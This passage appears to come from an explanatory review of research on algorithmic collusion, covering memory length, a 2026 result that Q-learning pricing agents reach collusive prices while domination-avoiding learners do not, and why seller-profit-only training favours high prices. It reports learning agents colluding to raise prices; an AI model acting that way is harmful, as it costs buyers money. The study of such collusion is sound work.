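A longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit in the selected outcome, because firms can always ignore the extra rounds. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method needs information about the game and agents that learn in coordinated stages, so it does not predict what existing pricing software will do.

Not all learning rules lead to collusion. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), Q-learning reached collusive prices, while two algorithms that learn to avoid actions with poor average results reached the competitive price. The paper also proves that some algorithms with low regret, meaning they would have gained little in hindsight by acting differently, can still reach arbitrarily high prices, so a guarantee of low regret does not by itself protect buyers.

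A rule that favours the best equilibrium for the players will favour high prices when the sellers are players and the buyers are not. Training on other games may not teach an agent to compete in markets, because the sellers' profits form an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that observes only those profits cannot distinguish a market from a game in which cooperation harms nobody. To compete in markets and still cooperate in harmless games, it would need to observe what happens to the buyers, and its training would have to reward it for taking their losses into account.
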